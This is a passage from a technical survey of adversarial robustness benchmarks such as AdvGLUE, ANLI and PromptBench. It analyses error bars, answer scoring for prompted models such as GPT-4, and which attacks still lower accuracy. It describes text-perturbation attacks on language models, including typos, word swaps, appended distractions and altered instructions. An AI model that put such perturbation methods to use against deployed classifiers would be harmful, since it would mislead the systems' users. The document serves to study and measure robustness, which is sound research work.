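| Rewritten sentences (SCPN, T3, AdvFever) | 50.2% | ALBERT, 63.8% |
| CheckList templates | 39.5% | T5, 69.0% |
| AdvSQuAD | 39.1% | FreeLB, 64.9% |
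| Appended distractions | 36.4% | ALBERT, 49.1% |
| Number tests | 30.6% | DeBERTa, 52.1% |
| ANLI | 19.3% | FreeLB, 29.0% |

The simplest automatic method, which adds irrelevant text such as "and true is true", lowered scores more than any other, including the searches for synonyms and typos. Wang and colleagues name typos and SememePSO as the most effective word-level attacks, but CompAttack was more effective than either on these averages. The five word-level attacks are within about six points of one another, so their order may not mean much.

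FreeLB's tiny overall advantage over RoBERTa comes from examples written by people or built from templates, including a lead of 29 points on CheckList and 30 on AdvSQuAD. It scored 4 to 8 points lower than RoBERTa on four of the five word-level attacks. SMART, by contrast, beat RoBERTa on all five word-level attacks but scored lower on AdvSQuAD and ANLI.

### Sampling error

A classifier's score on a fixed set is exact for the examples in that set. It becomes uncertain when we use it to estimate how the model would do on other examples made in the same way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. If a model's accuracy is *p* on *n* independent examples, the standard error and the 95% interval are:

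SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

interval = *p* ± 1.96 × SE

AdvGLUE's sentiment task has 148 examples in the development set and 1,420 in the test set. If a model scores 70%, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 63% to 77% on the development set and about 67.6% to 72.4% on the test set.

The real intervals are wider because the examples are not independent. AdvGLUE contains several versions of some source sentences. For instance, the "hu ge" typo and the added web address alter the same QNLI pair about the Dutch Republic. A model that misunderstands the original is likely to get both versions wrong. The sentiment test set has 1,262 examples derived from GLUE, but it had at most about 785 source sentences to draw on. If every source sentence had two versions, and a model always got both right or both wrong, the 1,420 examples would carry as much information as 710 independent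 ones, and the interval would grow from 2.4 to 3.4 points either way.

Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for how strongly results within a group of related questions agree. On three existing test sets, these were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the simple ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem, because it uses several paraphrases of one question, and handles it by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

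### Small groups of examples

The simple formula works badly for small groups and for scores near 0% or 100%. SMART with BERT got one of the 57 AdvSQuAD examples right, so the formula gives an interval from −1.7% to 5.2%, which includes impossible values. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that supposed 95% intervals based on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions they did worse. The researchers recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

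(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The Wilson interval cannot extend below 0% or above 100%. For the AdvSQuAD examples, it gives:

| Model | Correct out of 57 | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB with RoBERTa | 37 | 64.9% | 52% to 76% |
| DeBERTa | 31 | 54.4% | 42% to 67% |
| RoBERTa | 20 | 35.1% | 24% to 48% |
| BERT | 6 | 10.5% | 5% to 21% |
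| SMART with BERT | 1 | 1.8% | 0.3% to 9% |

The choice of examples alone could explain FreeLB's lead over DeBERTa, but its lead over RoBERTa is too large for that. Even the lead over RoBERTa is weak evidence of better language understanding, since all 57 examples have the same label.

Comparing separate intervals is a cautious test because it ignores that both models answered the same examples. A *paired* comparison uses the difference on each example, so shared difficulty cancels out. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments that pair the results and average out random variation in the models' answers can detect differences several times smaller. FreeLB got six more AdvSQuAD examples right than DeBERTa. If the models disagreed only on those six, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they disagreed on 20 examples,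 with FreeLB right on 13 and DeBERTa on 7, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The published totals fit both cases, so telling them apart requires each model's individual answers.

### Which differences are large enough

Wang and colleagues report no error bars for their averages. Applying the simple formula to each task and combining the results gives a margin of error of roughly 1.8 points either way for RoBERTa's average of 50.21. RTE has only 6% of the examples but contributes about two fifths of the variance. The margin for the difference between two models, treating their results as independent, is about 2.5 points. It would be about 3.5 points if the examples came in pairs and each model always got both examples in a pair right or both wrong.

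By this standard, DeBERTa, ALBERT and T5 did better than RoBERTa, which did better than ELECTRA and BERT. The order of DeBERTa and ALBERT is uncertain, since they are only 1.64 points apart, and FreeLB's gain of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance. SMART's gain with RoBERTa and its loss with BERT are borderline, while InfoBERT's loss of 4.17 points is a little clearer. The two later entries on the AdvGLUE leaderboard scored 62.49 in March 2022 and 65.45 in July 2022, and only the July entry is clearly ahead of DeBERTa.

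Ordinary GLUE has similar problems. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that the test sets for several of its tasks are too small for most attempted comparisons with the best models, so a real improvement would often not be statistically significant.

None of these intervals covers variation in training. Fine-tuning the same model with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the training examples and produces a slightly different classifier. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) found that such reruns can give very different scores on test sets designed to probe particular weaknesses, even when scores on ordinary test data are stable. The main cause was correlation between examples, which means that a small change in the model can alter its answers to many similar examples at once.

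RTE scores are especially sensitive to the seed. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on ordinary GLUE data, they reported variation of 1.7 for RTE and 0.3 for SST-2. One of their other training methods failed completely on RTE in one of five runs. SMART's 3.50-point advantage on AdvGLUE comes largely from RTE, so retraining both models could shrink or eliminate it.

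## Scoring prompted language models

To score a prompted model, researchers must word the instruction, decide whether to include solved examples, and convert each reply into a label, because the model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels as a fine-tuned classifier does. These choices can change a score by more than the attacks do.

### Turning a reply into a label

Suppose a model has to answer "positive" or "negative" for five altered review sentences. The replies in this table are invented. One scoring program accepts only the bare label, and the other takes the first label word in the reply.

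| Reply | Correct label | Bare label only | First label word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Negative" | Negative | Right | Right |
| "The sentiment is negative." | Negative | Wrong | Right |
| "This is not a positive review." | Negative | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The text is garbled, but it sounds positive." | Positive | Wrong | Right |
| "Neutral" | Positive | Wrong | Wrong |

The model's accuracy is 20% by the first rule and 60% by the second. A person reading the replies would put it at 80%.

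Researchers can avoid reading replies by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed labels and choosing the most probable label. The model then always gives an answer, as a classifier does. This method requires access to the probabilities, and the spelling of the labels can affect the results. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robustness Over Time* that Llama models split the label "not_entailment" into five tokens. These models often expressed the right meaning without matching the exact label, so they got no credit.

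A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the instruction and the test example. A *few-shot* prompt also contains a few solved examples, which show the model the task and the expected form of the answer.

A reply that fits none of the allowed labels is a *non-answer*. Counting non-answers as errors makes sense when the user needs a label, but the score then combines them with wrong labels caused by the attack.

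### ChatGPT on the development set

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT on 576 examples from AdvGLUE's public development set and on ANLI's third-round test set. AdvGLUE's test set was still private, and ChatGPT did not yet have a programming interface, which made large experiments difficult. They used zero-shot prompts and processed some replies by hand because the output of some models was hard to control.

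The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for ChatGPT and some of the other models, leaving out the sentiment task. The two text-davinci models are earlier models related to ChatGPT, and the DeBERTa model had been fine-tuned only on inference data.

| Model | QQP (78 examples) | MNLI (121) | QNLI (148) | RTE (81) | ANLI round 3 (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 55.3 |
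| text-davinci-003 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 62.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 28.2 | 54.6 | 45.3 | 35.8 | 68.8 |
| DeBERTa | 39.7 | 64.5 | 46.6 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-J | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BLOOM | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they match the error rate over all examples. For instance, ChatGPT's 18.0% on QQP is 14 errors out of 78. Since the paper doesn't report accuracy on the source sentences, we can't tell how many errors the attacks caused.

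ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every dataset. On ANLI it was right 44.7% of the time, about the same as the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI (44.4%), although ChatGPT received no examples. The AdvGLUE figures are less certain because the samples are small. For example, the 95% Wilson interval for ChatGPT's accuracy on QQP runs from 72% to 89%.

GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and BLOOM has 176 billion, yet their error rates are identical on all the adversarial datasets, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely, both models were scored as giving the same label for every example in a dataset, either because they always wrote it or because the researchers' processing filled it in. If so, their scores reflect only how common that label is. The text-davinci-003 result on QQP is also suspicious. That model beat text-davinci-002 on the other four datasets in the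 table but made almost twice as many errors on QQP and did worse than guessing. A poor fit between the instruction and the model could explain this, though the paper does not investigate it.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one QNLI example, the question is about the minimum required to teach in Canada, and the sentence says that most provinces require a second bachelor's degree, such as one in education. The official answer is that the sentence does not answer the question. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both answered that it does, as many people would if they saw only that sentence.

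### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the full test set

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's full test set. The set was still private, but the paper shares its first author with AdvGLUE. For each model they tried three zero-shot templates:

- Template 1 has a short task description and a basic system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message.
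- Template 2 has a more detailed task description.
- Template 3 has a longer system prompt, which warns that an adversary may have added typos, grammar errors or synonyms, and tells the model to ignore them.

They measured clean accuracy on the GLUE examples that correspond to the AdvGLUE test set, which makes the drops in accuracy more meaningful than those in the original AdvGLUE paper. In the next table, the drops and the last column are calculated from the published averages and non-answer rates. The last column is an estimate of accuracy on the examples the models answered, based on the assumption that non-answers were counted as errors.

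| Model | Template | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop (points) | Non-answers, clean → adversarial | Robust accuracy without non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 87.61% | 78.18% | 9.43 | 0.25% → 0.24% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 83.72% | 74.75% | 8.97 | 0.02% → 1.16% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 88.32% | 78.41% | 9.91 | 0.14% → 0.34% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 79.14% | 67.37% | 11.77 | 1.09% → 2.12% | 68.8% |
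| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 74.23% | 63.24% | 10.99 | 2.26% → 5.32% | 66.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 78.49% | 64.06% | 14.43 | 2.62% → 9.82% | 71.0% |
| Best leaderboard model | – | 92.66% | 65.77% | 26.89 | – | – |

Two of the drops in the paper do not match its averages. It lists a drop of 8.97 for GPT-4 under template 1, but the averages differ by 9.43. Since 8.97 is the correct figure for template 2, someone probably copied it into the wrong row. The paper also lists 10.17 instead of 10.99 for GPT-3.5 under template 2.

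The averages count MNLI twice because its data come in two parts, one with the same kinds of text as the training data and one with other kinds. Counting MNLI once would raise the best GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and leaderboard averages by between 1 and 2.4 points without changing their order. The leaderboard lists its top entry at 65.45 rather than 65.77, so it must calculate the average in some other way.

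With its best template, GPT-4 beats the leaderboard model by 12.6 points. GPT-3.5 beats it by only 1.6 points, and this lead disappears with templates 2 and 3. Choosing the best of three templates by test score also gives the GPT models a small unfair advantage.

GPT-3.5's accuracy drops by 11.77 points and the leaderboard model's by 26.89, but 13.5 of the 15.1 points between those drops come from GPT-3.5's lower clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher, so comparing the drops makes its advantage in robustness look much larger. The leaderboard model presumably did better on clean text because it had trained on GLUE's own examples.

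### How the template affects the score

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the template has no significant influence on robustness. The averages hide a large effect on QQP:

| Model and input | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, clean | 85.43% | 61.06% | 79.55% |
| GPT-3.5, adversarial | 81.99% | 56.16% | 72.98% |
| GPT-4, clean | 91.87% | 81.51% | 92.15% |
| GPT-4, adversarial | 92.18% | 83.41% | 88.86% |

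Changing from template 1 to template 2 lowered GPT-3.5's score on unaltered questions by about 24 points, while the attacks lowered its score by 3 to 7 points under any one template. The paper's conclusion is still partly right, since a template that lowers the scores on unaltered and attacked questions equally doesn't change the drop between them. But anyone comparing the robust accuracy of two prompted models needs to know which templates produced the scores.

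GPT-3.5 scored 3.3 points lower on adversarial text with template 3, which warns about an adversary, than with template 1. The share of non-answers was also 7.7 points higher. When GPT-3.5 did answer, it was right slightly more often with the warning (71.0%) than without it (68.8%), so the warning may have made the model less likely to answer rather than easier to fool. This comparison is rough, because the sentences that the model declined to label were probably harder than average.

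The two models failed to answer in different ways. GPT-3.5 often objected that a sentence was jumbled, unclear or ungrammatical. GPT-4 seldom did so, but often called the sentiment of a sentence "neutral", which was not one of the options. "Neutral" may be a fair description of a review that an attack has changed from praise to faint praise, but it scores the same as a complete misreading.

### Which attacks still worked

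Wang, Chen and colleagues also report an attack success rate for each method. These too appear to be plain error rates, since GPT-3.5's 10.52% on AdvSQuAD is 6 of all 57 examples. The last column in this table gives the average error rate of the ten fine-tuned models in the AdvGLUE paper. For rewritten sentences and appended distractions, the GPT figures are unweighted averages across the methods in each group.

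| Source of examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Ten fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 9.4% | 19.5% | 45.7% |
| TextFooler | 24.9% | 30.3% | 45.1% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 23.7% | 31.0% | 42.0% |
| SememePSO | 20.9% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| Rewritten sentences | 29.2% | 36.2% | 49.8% |
| Appended distractions | 35.3% | 46.3% | 63.6% |
| CheckList templates | 12.3% | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| Number tests | 29.4% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
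| AdvSQuAD | 0.0% | 10.5% | 60.9% |
| ANLI | 36.8% | 61.1% | 80.7% |

Typos were mostly no longer effective against GPT-4. Its error rate on TextBugger's examples was lower than its average error rate on clean text under template 1 (12.4%), so there is no sign that the misspellings hurt it overall. Individual typos could still change its answer. In one inference example, misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" turned a correct "no" into "yes". Adding irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true" was among the most effective methods, as it had been against the fine-tuned models.

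GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on examples that test understanding, such as the CheckList templates, where its error rate was 12.3%, compared with 42.5% for GPT-3.5. A perfect score on AdvSQuAD is weaker evidence of understanding, because all of its examples are labeled "false".

The paper reports that sentence-level attacks were more effective against GPT-3.5 than examples written by people or built from templates, with average success rates of 42.27% and 40.76%. But the five sentence-level rates actually average 40.21%, so the two groups were about equally effective. The averages for GPT-4 are correct and show a clear difference, with 31.61% for sentence-level attacks and 19.61% for the other group.

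### Altering the instruction

A prompted model also reads an instruction, which an attack program can alter in the same way as a test sentence. PromptBench, from the 2023 PromptRobust study, is a collection of such altered instructions, which can be used with unchanged test examples. The alterations come from seven methods. TextBugger and DeepWordBug make typos, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK substitute words, and two methods in the style of StressTest and CheckList add irrelevant text. The seventh imitates the English of non-native speakers by translating instructions from six languages into English.

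An edit to an AdvGLUE sentence affects one test example, while an edit to the instruction affects every example. According to Liu and colleagues, the PromptBench experiments mainly showed that language models are notably vulnerable to altered instructions. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* that edits to characters and words did the most damage in earlier work.

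They then measured this damage themselves, with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5, a smaller model trained to follow instructions. They took instructions from PromptBench and searched for the edits that most lowered accuracy, without changing the label words. For example, the typo program changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Evaluane the sentiment", and the word program changed it to "Estimating the emotion". The average drop rate was 7.7% for typos and 17.4% for word substitutions. By model, it was 19.2% for Llama 3 and 5.9% for Flan-T5. Because the searches aimed to lower accuracy, these figures should be higher than those for a fixed set of altered instructions.

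Agrawal and colleagues reduced the drop rate by 41.7% on average by asking the model to repair the instruction before using it. Repeating the repair up to five times brought the reduction to 44.3%, and a model fine-tuned for the job reached 59.2%. Another method replaced important words with alternatives that made the instruction more predictable to a language model. It raised the drop rate by 16.3%, which suggests that more predictable wording doesn't always preserve what the instruction asks for.

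Liu and colleagues separately tested altered instructions from PromptBench and altered sentences from AdvGLUE. The table shows zero-shot drop rates for three OpenAI model versions, out of the 33 model versions they tested. A negative rate means the model scored higher on the altered version.

| Model version | What was altered | MNLI | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Instruction | 4.2% | 11.2% | 14.7% |
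| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Test sentences | 6.3% | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Instruction | −0.1% | −0.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Test sentences | −7.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | Instruction | 1.3% | −1.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | Test sentences | 9.0% | 3.0% | 12.2% |

On MNLI and QQP, the altered instructions barely affected GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5, adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the drop rate from altered instructions from 11.2% to 2.5% on QQP and from 14.7% to 4.0% on QNLI, presumably because the examples make the task clear. The examples helped less when the test sentences were altered, with the drop rate falling from 14.7% to 7.8% on QNLI but rising from 2.0% to 6.3% on QQP.

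Altered instructions are a less realistic attack than altered sentences. In most applications, the developer writes the instruction and an outsider supplies only the text to classify. A test like PromptBench therefore mostly measures how well a model handles careless or unusual wording by the developer.

### Successive versions of the same model

Liu and colleagues studied whether newer versions of language models are more robust. The 2026 revision covers 10 GPT versions, 13 Llama models and 10 Qwen models. They found that newer versions are not consistently more robust, and neither are larger models.

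One of their main examples is v1106, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 18.9%, while the versions before and after it scored 87.4% and 74.2%. SST-2 has two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. Either v1106 nearly reversed the labels, or most of its replies contained no usable label. Liu and colleagues inspected the replies and found that the model often ignored the required answer format. If its usable answers were right 87.4% of the time, only about 22% of its replies were usable.

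Altering the instruction cut v1106's accuracy from about 19% to 3.8%, a loss of 15 points and a drop rate of 79%. The drop rate is high because the starting accuracy was low, so it is weak evidence of extreme fragility. In 14 of 15 zero-shot comparisons, v1106 had the highest drop rate of the three GPT-3.5 versions. With solved examples in the prompt, altering those examples raised its accuracy on QQP by 79%. These large changes in both directions probably reflect how often the model used the right format. v1106 was a bad upgrade for developers whose programs need the exact label, but the results do not show that adversarial edits had become better at making it misunderstand a sentence.

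Some of the RTE results have a similar problem. With solved examples in the prompt, the drop rate from altered test sentences was exactly 19.7% for all three GPT-3.5 versions and all four GPT-4 versions, and exactly −24.6% for 11 of the 13 Llama models. Different models would not agree to a tenth of a percent if each were judging the sentences. The GPT models would get their figure by always answering "entailment", and the Llama models theirs by always answering "not entailment", if "entailment" was correct for 55.5% of the clean pairs and 44.6% of the altered ones. In that case the drop rates reflect only the mix of labels in the two sets.

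QNLI was worse for some models. With three solved examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct had a drop rate of −634% when everything in the prompt was altered, so its score was more than seven times its clean score. Since no score can exceed 100%, its clean accuracy was at most 13.6%, on a task with two labels. The 7B version of Qwen2 scored 1.9% on RTE and 5.3% on QNLI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels cause problems on QNLI and warn against relying on the drop rate alone, but they still count several of these results as evidence that robustness did not improve.

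The comparison between versions of GPT-4o is more credible, because those models gave plausible scores. From the May 2024 version to the November 2024 version, the zero-shot drop rate on altered test sentences fell from 17.2% to 12.2% on QNLI and from 11.6% to 9.0% on MNLI. The paper's text, however, states that the drop rate decreased only on RTE. With solved examples in the prompt, the rate on MNLI rose from 15.6% to 17.3%. These mixed results suggest that upgrades brought no reliable gain.

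The study also shows that a model's name may not identify which version researchers tested. From January 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the same tests every week. In mid-February, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. Clean accuracy then fell noticeably on MNLI and QNLI and rose on QQP. A score published under the general name without a date would have been impossible to reproduce a month later.

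### Scores for newer models

The newest models in Liu and colleagues' study are the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Qwen3 (2025). There appear to be no published AdvGLUE scores for the leading models of 2026, including *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-4's 2023 score of 78.41% is therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Qwen3 can work as a reasoning model, but Liu and colleagues did not test it that way. They limited replies on classification tasks to the length of a label, which left no room for intermediate steps. Written reasoning might help a model answer correctly despite a typo or an irrelevant web address, but it would also give a scoring program much more text in which to find the wrong label word.

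Later research on prompted models has used AdvGLUE's successor, AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust*, for instance, measures the robustness of compressed models by how much their performance drops on it. Unusable replies can distort this measure too. If compression damaged a model so badly that it no longer followed the answer format, its accuracy would be zero on both clean and altered text, so the measured drop would also be zero.

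## Test sets for sentiment classification

The papers that introduced TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO all report tests on film reviews. Sentiment is a convenient task for this work. With only two labels, there is only one possible wrong answer, so the attacker doesn't have to aim for a particular mistake. People also find the task easy, and more than twice as many crowd workers qualified to check AdvGLUE's sentiment examples as its MNLI examples. Labelled data are also plentiful. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *DynaSent* that most sentiment datasets come from customer reviews, which the author has usually already labelled with a star rating.

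Single words also reveal much about a review's sentiment. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear classifier on 19,000 reviews, using the words in each review but not their order. It classified 87.8% of test reviews correctly, compared with 93.2% for BERT. An attacker may therefore be able to change a classifier's answer by changing a few words. Some of the words that linear classifiers relied on don't express an opinion. "Romantic" and "lives" counted towards a favourable review, while "horror", "script" and "minutes" counted against one.

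### The ordinary datasets

Attacks on sentiment classifiers often start from one of these five datasets:

| Dataset | Text | Size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, plus shorter phrases in the training data | 67,349 training, 872 development and 1,821 test examples | Readers, who rated each phrase on a five-point scale |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentences from film reviews, about 20 words each | 11,855 sentences in the version used for SST | The verdict of the review that each sentence came from |
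| IMDb | Full film reviews, about 215 words each | 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews | The author's rating: 1 to 4 stars is negative, 7 to 10 is positive |
| Yelp | Full reviews of businesses | 650,000 training and 50,000 test reviews | The author's rating, from 1 to 5 stars |
| Amazon | Full product reviews | 3,000,000 training and 650,000 test reviews | The author's rating, from 1 to 5 stars |

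The two-label film-review datasets look clear-cut partly because they leave out the middle of the scale. IMDb has no reviews with 5 or 6 stars. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, drops 228 neutral sentences from the treebank's 1,100 development sentences, leaving 872.

Even some of those 872 sentences are unclear. Potts and colleagues had five crowd workers relabel each one as positive, negative, mixed, or having no sentiment. The majority chose the SST-2 label for 726 sentences (83%) and the opposite label for seven. For the remaining 139 (16%), the majority chose mixed or no sentiment, or there was no majority. AdvGLUE's attack programs started from these 872 sentences, so about one source sentence in six was arguably unclear before it was altered. With only two options, most people would probably still have picked the official label for many of the unclear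 ones.

### How length changes an attack

A longer text gives an attacker more places to make a change, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of words. AdvGLUE's 15% limit allows three changed words in a sentence of 20 words and 32 in a review of 215. If every word has ten possible substitutes, there are about 1.1 million ways to change exactly three words of the sentence and about 1.6 billion ways to change exactly three words of the review.

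A long review repeats its opinion in many places, so an attacker usually has to change more words to flip the model's answer. The human editors in Kaushik and colleagues' study faced the same problem when they rewrote IMDb reviews to reverse the sentiment. Two people edited each review separately, and the researchers measured how much the locations of their edits overlapped. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, but only 16.2% for those of more than 300, because there are more ways to reverse the verdict of a long review.

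These effects seem to roughly cancel out for TextFooler, which left BERT with an accuracy of 11.5% on single review sentences and 13.6% on full reviews. Attacking the full reviews took about seven times as many queries. Human readers do better with the longer text, because they can still find the author's opinion elsewhere if an attack spoils one phrase.

### AdvGLUE's sentiment sentences

AdvGLUE's sentiment part has 1,420 test sentences, which were hidden until January 2024, and 148 public development sentences. The development set is still easy to obtain, for instance through TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. The next table divides the test sentences by type of attack and gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, for the sentences that passed the human check.

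| Source | Test sentences | Share | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 204 | 14% | 0.49 |
| TextBugger | 197 | 14% | 0.67 |
| SememePSO | 175 | 12% | 0.51 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 91 | 6% | 0.45 |
| CompAttack | 64 | 5% | 0.46 |
| Rewritten sentences (SCPN, T3, AdvFever) | 211 | 15% | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Appended distractions | 320 | 23% | Not checked |
| CheckList templates | 158 | 11% | Not checked |

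About half of the sentences contain changed words. In the largest single group, irrelevant text is added to an otherwise intact review.

In the test set, 830 sentences are positive and 590 negative, so a program that always answers "positive" scores 58.5%. Five of the ten fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested did better, two of them only barely:

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | AdvGLUE sentiment accuracy | Drop (points) |
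|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 95.18% | 66.83% | 28.35 |
| FreeLB with RoBERTa | 96.44% | 61.69% | 34.75 |
| T5 | 95.53% | 60.56% | 34.97 |
| ELECTRA | 97.13% | 58.59% | 38.54 |
| RoBERTa | 95.99% | 58.52% | 37.47 |
| DeBERTa | 96.33% | 57.89% | 38.44 |
| SMART with RoBERTa | 96.56% | 50.92% | 45.64 |
| InfoBERT with RoBERTa | 96.22% | 47.61% | 48.61 |
| BERT | 93.23% | 33.03% | 60.20 |
| SMART with BERT | 93.35% | 25.21% | 68.14 |

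All ten models score between 93% and 97% on ordinary SST-2 sentences, but between 25% and 67% on the altered ones. RoBERTa got one more sentence right than a program that always answers "positive", and ELECTRA got two more. Only ALBERT scores well above that program. DeBERTa, which has the highest average over AdvGLUE's five tasks, scores slightly below it.

None of the robust training methods clearly improved RoBERTa's sentiment score. SMART, the only one with a clear gain on the five-task average, lowered it by 7.6 points, and InfoBERT lowered it by 10.9. FreeLB raised it by 3.2 points, but with this number of sentences, that gain could be due to chance.

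GPT-4 scored between 67.95% and 75.07% on the same sentences, depending on which of three prompt templates Wang, Chen and colleagues used. It classified about 100 more sentences correctly with the best template than with the worst. With the worst template, it beat ALBERT by only about 16 sentences, too few to show that GPT-4 is better.

The new labels that Potts and colleagues collected suggest that some of GPT-4's "neutral" replies, which counted as errors, were reasonable.

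### From "less funny" to "smaller funny"

It can be hard to decide whether a sentence still has its original label after an adversarial edit. In one example on AdvGLUE's page for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), a negative sentence calls a clever idea "far less funny than the original". BERT-ATTACK changed "less" to "smaller", and the surrogate models then predicted "positive".

A reader who takes "smaller" as a mistake for "less" will still read the sentence as negative. But "far smaller funny" is ungrammatical, and a reader who ignores "far smaller" is left with a clever idea and the word "funny", which sound like praise. The models may have done something similar.

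The sentence is in the benchmark, so at least four of five annotators must have called it negative. Each batch they saw contained ten examples from the same attack, so after a few they may have learned to read through odd substitutions, whereas a model normally receives each sentence on its own, with no indication that a word may have been swapped. The label is defensible, but the example partly tests whether a model can repair broken English. It is weaker evidence of a fault than the "bybble" example, which nobody would misread as criticism.

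Annotator agreement figures suggest that many of the sentiment examples were harder to judge than ordinary text. Kappa was 0.74 on ordinary SST-2 sentences, 0.26 on attacked ones before the human check, and 0.52 after it. Assuming the two labels occur in roughly the same proportions as in the test set, this means two annotators agreed about 87%, 64% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

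We can also estimate from the last figure how often the annotators were unanimous. Every sentence that passed the check had either a unanimous vote, in which all ten pairs of annotators agreed, or one dissenter, in which case six pairs agreed. For 77% of pairs to agree overall, about 40% of the sentences must have had unanimous votes. For BERT-ATTACK's sentences, only about a third would have been unanimous. When a model gets one of these sentences wrong, there is a good chance that one of the five annotators did too.

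### Edits that reverse the correct answer

The edits in the examples so far are meant to preserve sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues instead asked crowd workers to reverse it, rewriting negative IMDb reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. They told the workers to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

The researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews to keep the work manageable, then sampled 2,500 from the rest. Two workers revised each review, and the researchers read all the revisions and rejected about 2%. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the others, the researchers picked one at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

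Some edits are very small. In one review, "worst ever scenes" became "wildest ever scenes", and the rating changed from 3 out of 10 to 8. In another, a world that "is fantastic" became one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Other workers suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around words of praise.

The next table shows how the linear classifier and BERT did on the original test reviews and on the revised ones.

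| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,707 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

When trained on 1,707 original reviews, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned to use words such as "horror" and "romantic", which the workers left in place when they reversed the verdict. BERT lost only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that these accidental patterns affected it less because it had already been trained on so much text.

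Training on both versions of each review breaks the link between such words and the label, because the same word then appears in a positive and a negative text. It also improved BERT's scores on other kinds of text. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews and no revisions, scores rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

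However, the revised reviews have patterns of their own. The linear classifier reached 91.2% accuracy on them after training on 1,707 revised reviews, which was higher than its accuracy on original reviews with over ten times the training data. The words that workers most often inserted to make a review positive include "great", "good" and "best", so a model trained on some revised reviews can probably recognise others by their stock vocabulary. BERT also distinguished revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy.

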